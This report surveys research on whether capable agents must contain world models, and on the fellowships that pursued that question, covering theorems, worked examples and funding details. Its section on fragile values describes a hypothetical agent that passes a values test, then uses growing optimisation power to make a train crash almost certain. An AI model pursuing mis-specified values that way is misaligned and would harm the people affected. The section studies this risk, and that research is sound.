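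ΔH_blind is the most entropy a blind policy can remove under any distribution of hidden strings, which here is one bit. The blind player's gain of 0.06 bits is smaller because it assumes that all 32 strings are equally likely. If the hidden string is instead 00000 or 11111 with equal chance, always guessing 11111 makes the output 00000 every time and removes one bit. No blind policy can remove more, since any fixed guess maps at most two strings to the same output. The player who sees everything removes five bits, so the theorem guarantees at least four bits of mutual information (the true figure is five). The player who sees two bits removes only 0.36 bits, which is less than ΔH_blind, so the theorem does not imply that this player knows anything about the string.

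The maximum must cover every starting distribution because the proof conditions on the action. Once we know that the policy took action a, the state no longer has its original distribution, and for the new distribution the policy is no different from a blind one that always takes a. Therefore H(X|A) − H(Y|A) is at most ΔH_blind. Knowing the action cannot raise the average entropy of the outcome, so H(Y|A) is at most H(Y), and rearranging gives the inequality.

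In some environments this makes the blind term far too large. Suppose typing the right 50-bit code into a keypad clears a million random bits from a machine's memory. If the code is random, a blind policy has one chance in 2^50 of guessing it. But the maximum also covers the case where the code is always the same, and in that case a blind policy can clear the million bits too. The theorem therefore does not require a policy that always enters a random code correctly to have any information about the code, although such a policy clearly does. Where the theorem does guarantee information, a policy can get it just by copying the state, as the player who sees all five bits does.

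### Information about the environment's rules

To predict what actions would do, a world model needs both the current state and the environment's rules, which are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about these probabilities in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They posted the first version in February 2026 as *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*.

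The environment has n states and m actions. The policy is deterministic, has no memory and observes the full state. The reward it maximises can be any non-constant function of the state. Someone who starts with a uniform distribution over all possible rules for the environment, and then learns which policy is optimal, gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about those rules. This holds whether the policy maximises total reward over a fixed period (with a minor exception for a single step), discounted total reward or long-run average reward.

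To prove this, Harwood and colleagues count the mⁿ possible policies, one for each way of assigning an action to every state. If one policy is optimal in some environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of another policy's actions in every state produces an equally probable environment where the other policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the environments, and because ties have probability zero, that share is 1/mⁿ. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

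With ten rooms and four actions, that comes to 20 bits. The rules consist of 360 independent probabilities, so 20 bits describe them very incompletely. A table of the policy, with two bits for each room, also takes exactly 20 bits, so one can't use the theorem to tell a table from a planner. Even a policy that turns left in every room carries 20 bits about any environment where it is optimal, because it is optimal in only about one environment in a million. The bits measure what an observer could infer after being told that the policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form of an internal model, and they leave nearly optimal policies to later work.

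### Recovering the rules from choices

One can learn much more from a policy that accepts many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that sees the state in full. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of each transition probability, with a limit on the error.

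The estimates come from offering the agent paired goals. Suppose a robot has to push a sticking door ten times, and the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The robot may aim either for at most r openings, in which case it has to turn left at the start, or for more than r, in which case it has to turn right. When r is 6, the chance of at most r openings is about 0.35, so a good robot turns right. When r is 7, the chance is 0.62, so it turns left. The switch shows that the median number of openings is 7, which puts the door's probability of opening near 0.7. If δ is 0.1, the robot may choose the worse goal, but only when that goal's chance of success is at least nine-tenths of the better one's, so the value of r at which it switches cannot move far.

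If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 201 and a shortfall δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.053. A depth of 201 allows 100 pushes, since each push takes two sub-goals (making the attempt and getting the result) and the opening turn takes one. The error approaches zero as depth increases for any δ below 1, although at a δ of 0.99 the agent would need a depth of 20,001 to guarantee an error of at most 0.05. The model can miss rare events. If the door jams once in a thousand pushes, a depth of 201 and a δ of 0.1 allow an error of 0.0033, more than three times the true probability of 0.001.

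The agent's goals must also extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step without its choices giving any useful bound on any transition probability.

In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. A simplified method still recovered a model of the environment from them, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for recovering a model, at least in small environments.

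These agents face many goals in one environment, while the agent-structure problem is about success across many environments. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues explain that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose a lamp above a door comes on just as the door locks. The robot can predict that the two will happen together without knowing whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp's circuit controls the lock. But if somebody cuts the wire to the lamp, the robot needs to know which controls which to predict whether the door will still lock.

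### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent with a δ of 1/2 could toss a coin over each pair of goals. Exactly one of the two results must occur, so the coin would give it a success rate of one half, which is always at least half the best possible, and its choices would reveal nothing. With k pushes, and so a depth of 2k + 1, Cifuentes's limit on the error is

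√(2P(1 − P)L / k) + 2L/(3k) + 1/k, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

This still shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With a probability of 0.5, a depth of 201 and a δ of 0.1, it is about 0.079 instead of 0.053.

The same limit holds when the agent has only partial observations, and even when all states look alike, because the goals have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as the goal requires, so the only decision that matters is the first turn. The goals also refer to real states, so the robot can achieve one without noticing. If they referred to observations, a robot in a world where everything looked alike would not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The theorem allows for hidden states, as Wentworth requires, but the robot never has to work out where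 it is.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent does not randomise. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as the door opening several times in a row or staying shut several times in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.7, three openings in a row (0.343) are more likely than the door staying shut once (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are not. We can infer from an optimal robot's choices in these two cases that the probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than 1/√n. The proof also covers imperfect agents, again with δ below 1/2.

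### A recoverable model and a separate one

Richens and colleagues argue that the recovered model must be encoded inside the agent. A network's choices are a function of its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, so any information about the world in the choices must also be in the activations. This argument shows that the activations contain the information, but not that any one part of the network holds the model.

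Suppose someone records the robot's opening turn for the ten-push goals in a table. The entry is "right" for r from 0 to 6 and "left" for r from 7 to 10. The table doesn't contain the number 0.7, and no single row is enough to work it out, but the recovery method finds it from where the entries change. After the opening turn, the robot only has to keep returning to the door and pushing, which it can do without knowing the probability. Tables like this for every transition would yield a complete set of rules, yet the robot would have no component it consults to predict what an action would do. Flint's loop, which never stores a best model, would also yield a complete set of rules if its plans were good enough.

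Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, but they say it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The method can also miss a model that the agent has. If an agent knew the rules well but planned badly, its choices would give poor estimates of them, though researchers might still find what it knew by examining its activations.

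One way to test for a separate model is to try changing it. If a planner stores the door's probability in one place, an engineer can replace 0.7 with 0.2 and all the planner's answers about the door will change to match. In the table, the engineer would have to correct the rows one at a time. Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to establish a world model risks circularity, since an agent that adapts consistently to the change must already have a causal model. This is a problem for a proof that tries to derive the model from behaviour, but seems less of a problem for an experiment, because the answers may fail to change consistently.

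None of these theorems excludes the table, because none limits the length of the policy's program. Under such a limit, the obvious program that handles any number of pushes stores 0.7 and turns left whenever r is at least 0.7 times the number of pushes. This program holds one small piece of a world model in one place, but it still does not search for a plan.

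## How have fellows built projects around the problem, and how well has that worked?

Harwood, Cross and Cifuentes worked with Dovetail, which pays fellows to research agent foundations for a few months at a time. Kwa and Altair had each tried earlier to bring new people to the agent-structure problem. Kwa offered a cash prize in 2022, and Altair led a team of newcomers in early 2024.

### Kwa's bounty

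Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who found a precise statement of the theorem and proved it before Wentworth did. A disproof would also count if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement, and Kwa promised proportional rewards for partial contributions. The prize would fall to zero over about a year, as Wentworth completed a series of essays meant to end with the proof. Kwa thought it plausible that someone without much background could do meaningful work.

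Other people then asked Wentworth about prizes of their own, and usually wanted him to judge the entries. He thought this was a lot to ask, because good alignment problems are rarely fully formal and a judge has to keep explaining to entrants why their solutions solve some other problem. He was willing in principle, provided the announcement linked to his clarification of the problem and borrowed heavily from it. If more than about four entries came in, someone else also had to check them first for the mistakes he had listed, such as proving only behavioural equivalence.

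Nobody can have earned the full $5,000, because nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. It is unclear whether Kwa paid for any partial work. Kwa published posts between May 2022 and September 2026 on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appears, but none of their titles mentions a winner or a payment.

### The camp team and the first fellowship

Altair's 2024 team was part of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers join a research project under someone more experienced. The team broke the agent-structure problem into the smaller questions of what structure is and what makes something a model, a planning module or a heuristic. The theorem Altair hopes for needs answers to all of them. Without an account of heuristics, for example, it is hard to say how keeping one hand on the wall of a maze differs from having a plan. Altair's final presentation for the camp, a talk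 on structure included in Dovetail's *Our Writings*, suggested measuring the distance between algorithms in bits.

The team did not get much further. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), Altair recalls that they spent most of the three months catching up on AI safety and agent foundations, which left too little time for research. The camp did help him find a long-term colleague. According to Dovetail, Harwood came to agent foundations through the camp, and he published the lower bound on the length of lookup tables a year later.

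Altair then repeated the format with paid fellows, funded by a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI. Fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three, and one member of the camp team joined them automatically. He turned down applicants whose interests were too far from his, whose mathematics was too weak, or who were too advanced for him to help. By mid-February 2025 he had paid the four fellows about $24,000 at $25 an hour, or about 240 hours of work each. Kwa's full prize would have covered 200 hours in total at that rate.

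The fellows wrote four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two opinion pieces. The original results were probably Harwood's bound and a proof listed by Dovetail that extends the Good Regulator theorem to regulators that cannot see their surroundings perfectly. Altair encourages explainers because people starting a project have to work out what the papers mean anyway, and writing it down shows them what they don't yet understand. He concedes that writing explainers may take time away from new results.

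There were no papers, and Altair explained that no results yet deserved one. He thought that projects of similar length which do produce papers mostly run experiments. A team can train a small model in three months and write up the results even if they are unexpected, but a failed attempt to define "planning module" is much harder to publish. Altair also partly blamed his own level of skill, and wrote that in three years of research he had "not produced a result".

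Part of the trouble was how Altair organised the work. He let the fellows follow their own interests, and they chose four different projects, so they collaborated less. He couldn't keep up with the technical side of all four, which made him less useful to them. He later thought that some of the fellows would have been equally happy with a different project and could have worked together. He also wished he had asked them to present their work to one another after a few weeks. The four separate projects are therefore only weak evidence that the agent-structure problem is a poor shared target, since he didn't ask the fellows to share it.

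Altair also tried to hire contractors to write two proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These were for the Good Regulator theorem and the internal model principle, a related result from control theory. Many people were interested, but he decided the work would cost far more than it was worth. By late 2026, AI systems could write long Lean proofs, so the two theorems would probably be much cheaper to formalise now. But Lean checks only that a proof follows from its definitions, and choosing the right definitions is a separate task.

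### The ARIA cohorts

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the next fellowships through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dovetail advertised the first in 2025, with Harwood and Altair as joint leaders. It lasted ten weeks, with an extension to a year for some fellows, and paid £36,000 a year pro rata, or about £6,900 for ten full-time weeks. Dovetail paid promising applicants £200 to write a detailed research proposal, which took six to ten hours. The group planned to meet two to five times a week. Dovetail warned in the advertisement that results in this area seemed to take longer than ten weeks, but it still required a write-up from every fellow.

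It also estimated that newcomers needed about six weeks to get up to speed. After the first fellowship, Altair had estimated three months. The two estimates may be close, because the first fellows worked part-time and averaged 240 hours, or six full-time weeks.

The advertisement suggested six projects, and the agent-structure problem as a whole was not one of them. Most started from mathematics that already existed. At least four have a close counterpart in what the group did next:

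| Project suggested in 2025 | Later work |
|---|---|
| Extend Touchette and Lloyd's inequality to several time steps, or from entropy to utility | Harwood, Faustino and Altair's calculation for policies that maximise reward over many steps |
| Find more plausible goals for Richens and colleagues' theorem | Cifuentes's proof with simpler goals |
| Compare utility functions with the rewards used in reinforcement learning | Guillermo Martin's talk on the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising a sum of rewards can express any goal |
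| Formalise the fragility of value | A 2026 paper by Cross and three colleagues |

The calculation by Harwood and colleagues, who include Altair, appeared about a year after his remark about having no results. It removes the same two restrictions, though it is not strictly an extension of Touchette and Lloyd's inequality.

Altair's schedule of closing talks, *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* (2026), lists five between 31 January and 17 February. Besides Martin, the speakers were Cifuentes and Margot Stakenborg, each on world models, Léo Cymbalista on computational mechanics (a theory of how to predict a process from its past), and Cross on robust policies. Cifuentes's project shows that about ten weeks can be enough to produce a paper. Cifuentes became a fellow in November 2025, gave the talk on 31 January and dated the paper 4 February. Richens and colleagues had already set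 the definitions and found a method of proof, so Cifuentes could ask which of their assumptions the theorem needed.

Cross was the one who took on the agent-structure problem directly. The aim of *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* was to find one case in which robust behaviour alone reveals something about a policy's structure. The paper achieved this, although the structure was only a pair of loops.

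### From agent structure to fragile values

The group's next paper was about a different problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent could pass a strict test of its values and still bring about a catastrophe. In their simplest model, the world has N possible states, and people give each one a value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. The agent then optimises the world with increasing power, which concentrates probability on the states it values most.

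If people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, an agent that drives expected human value to its minimum can pass the test whenever β is at least 1/N, meaning that the test allows a mistake about at least one state. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches and four states, in one of which both trains turn and crash. An agent that agrees with people about the other three states but gives the crash a value of 1 passes any test with a β of 1/4 or more, and with enough power it makes the crash almost certain. With twenty switches there are about a million states, and a test that excludes every such agent cannot allow a mistake about any of them.

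The theorem shows that such an agent could get through, but not that training is likely to produce one. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026), an informal account of the paper, Cross explains that a probability would require a prior over the value functions that training might produce. One obvious prior gives simpler functions more weight, but the probability of catastrophe can then be made as high or as low as one likes by changing the universal computer used to measure simplicity. Cross has since written a separate post about probabilities under simplicity priors. The same difficulty arises for agent structure, because Altair suggested scoring policies across environments with more weight on simpler environments, and a policy's score would then also depend on the choice of computer.

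Otherwise, the paper has little to do with the agent-structure problem. It assumes the agent has a value function and optimises for it, which is part of what a theorem about agent structure would have to prove.

Dovetail recruited again in 2026. The Oxford Mathematical Institute posted a call in April for strong mathematicians, with or without AI safety experience. The fellowship again lasted ten weeks and was open only to UK residents, according to Effective Altruism's *Research Fellowship (2026)*. Altair has since announced another round of closing talks.

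### Is it a good problem to share?

The problem has some clear advantages for a group. Wentworth's list of non-solutions can save a newcomer weeks, for instance by ruling out coherence theorems at the start. The problem can also be divided into smaller ones. One component, according to Harwood and colleagues, is whether good performance requires a world model, and they could calculate something about that component without having to define a planner.

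Altair would find a proof and a disproof equally exciting, which should suit a fellow who does not know which way the answer will go. But a disproof is harder to finish, because Wentworth holds it to a higher standard. A fellow who spends ten weeks on a counterexample may end up with only an amendment to the question.

The most serious drawback is that the problem has no precise statement. Garrabrant called his question badly specified, and Altair says his own outline is not yet a conjecture. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges that its problems lack "well-defined success criteria", and treats finding definitions that people will agree on as part of the work. Someone has to judge whether each attempt addresses the intended problem. With a bounty, the entrant hears that judgement only after doing the work, and Wentworth dreaded that conversation. A supervisor who meets a fellow every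 week can object before the fellow has written a proof.

In 2026, Cross, Cifuentes, and Harwood and colleagues all took their basic description of the environment from Richens and colleagues, who were outside the group. This gave them something definite to prove theorems about, which Altair's outline could not yet provide. But it also moved them away from Wentworth's version of the problem, in which a policy has to cope with hidden parts of its environment.

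These theorems also can't simply be combined, because they make different assumptions about what a policy remembers and how many goals it accepts. Fellows working on the problem have found theorems they can prove, but so far no one has combined those theorems into a larger one.

### Choosing a theory problem for fellows

A supervisor with a similar problem could begin by giving each fellow a published theorem and one assumption to change. Cifuentes produced a paper this way about three months after starting a fellowship, and most of Dovetail's suggested projects had a similar form. The evidence for this approach is limited, because Dovetail also added a second leader and introduced paid proposals between its first two fellowships. Any of these changes could have helped, as could the particular fellows' abilities.

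The budget should cover the time it takes to learn the field. An explainer is a realistic goal for a fellow who is still learning after ten weeks, and the supervisor can then keep some people on for longer. Cross and Cymbalista gave their talks in the winter and published the paper on fragile values with two colleagues in the summer. Paying £200 for a proposal, about 3 per cent of the cost of ten full-time weeks, is a cheap way to find out early whether an applicant can turn a vague question into a project.

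Altair advised having people share projects and present them to each other early. It is unclear from the record whether this works for a first cohort. It would at least have dealt with the problem he described, where one supervisor was trying to follow four unrelated pieces of mathematics.

Fellows working on a tractable piece can easily lose sight of the original question, so a supervisor should ask them to write down what would remain open if they succeeded. Cross did this by proposing stronger assumptions about the environment as a next step, which another fellow could take up.
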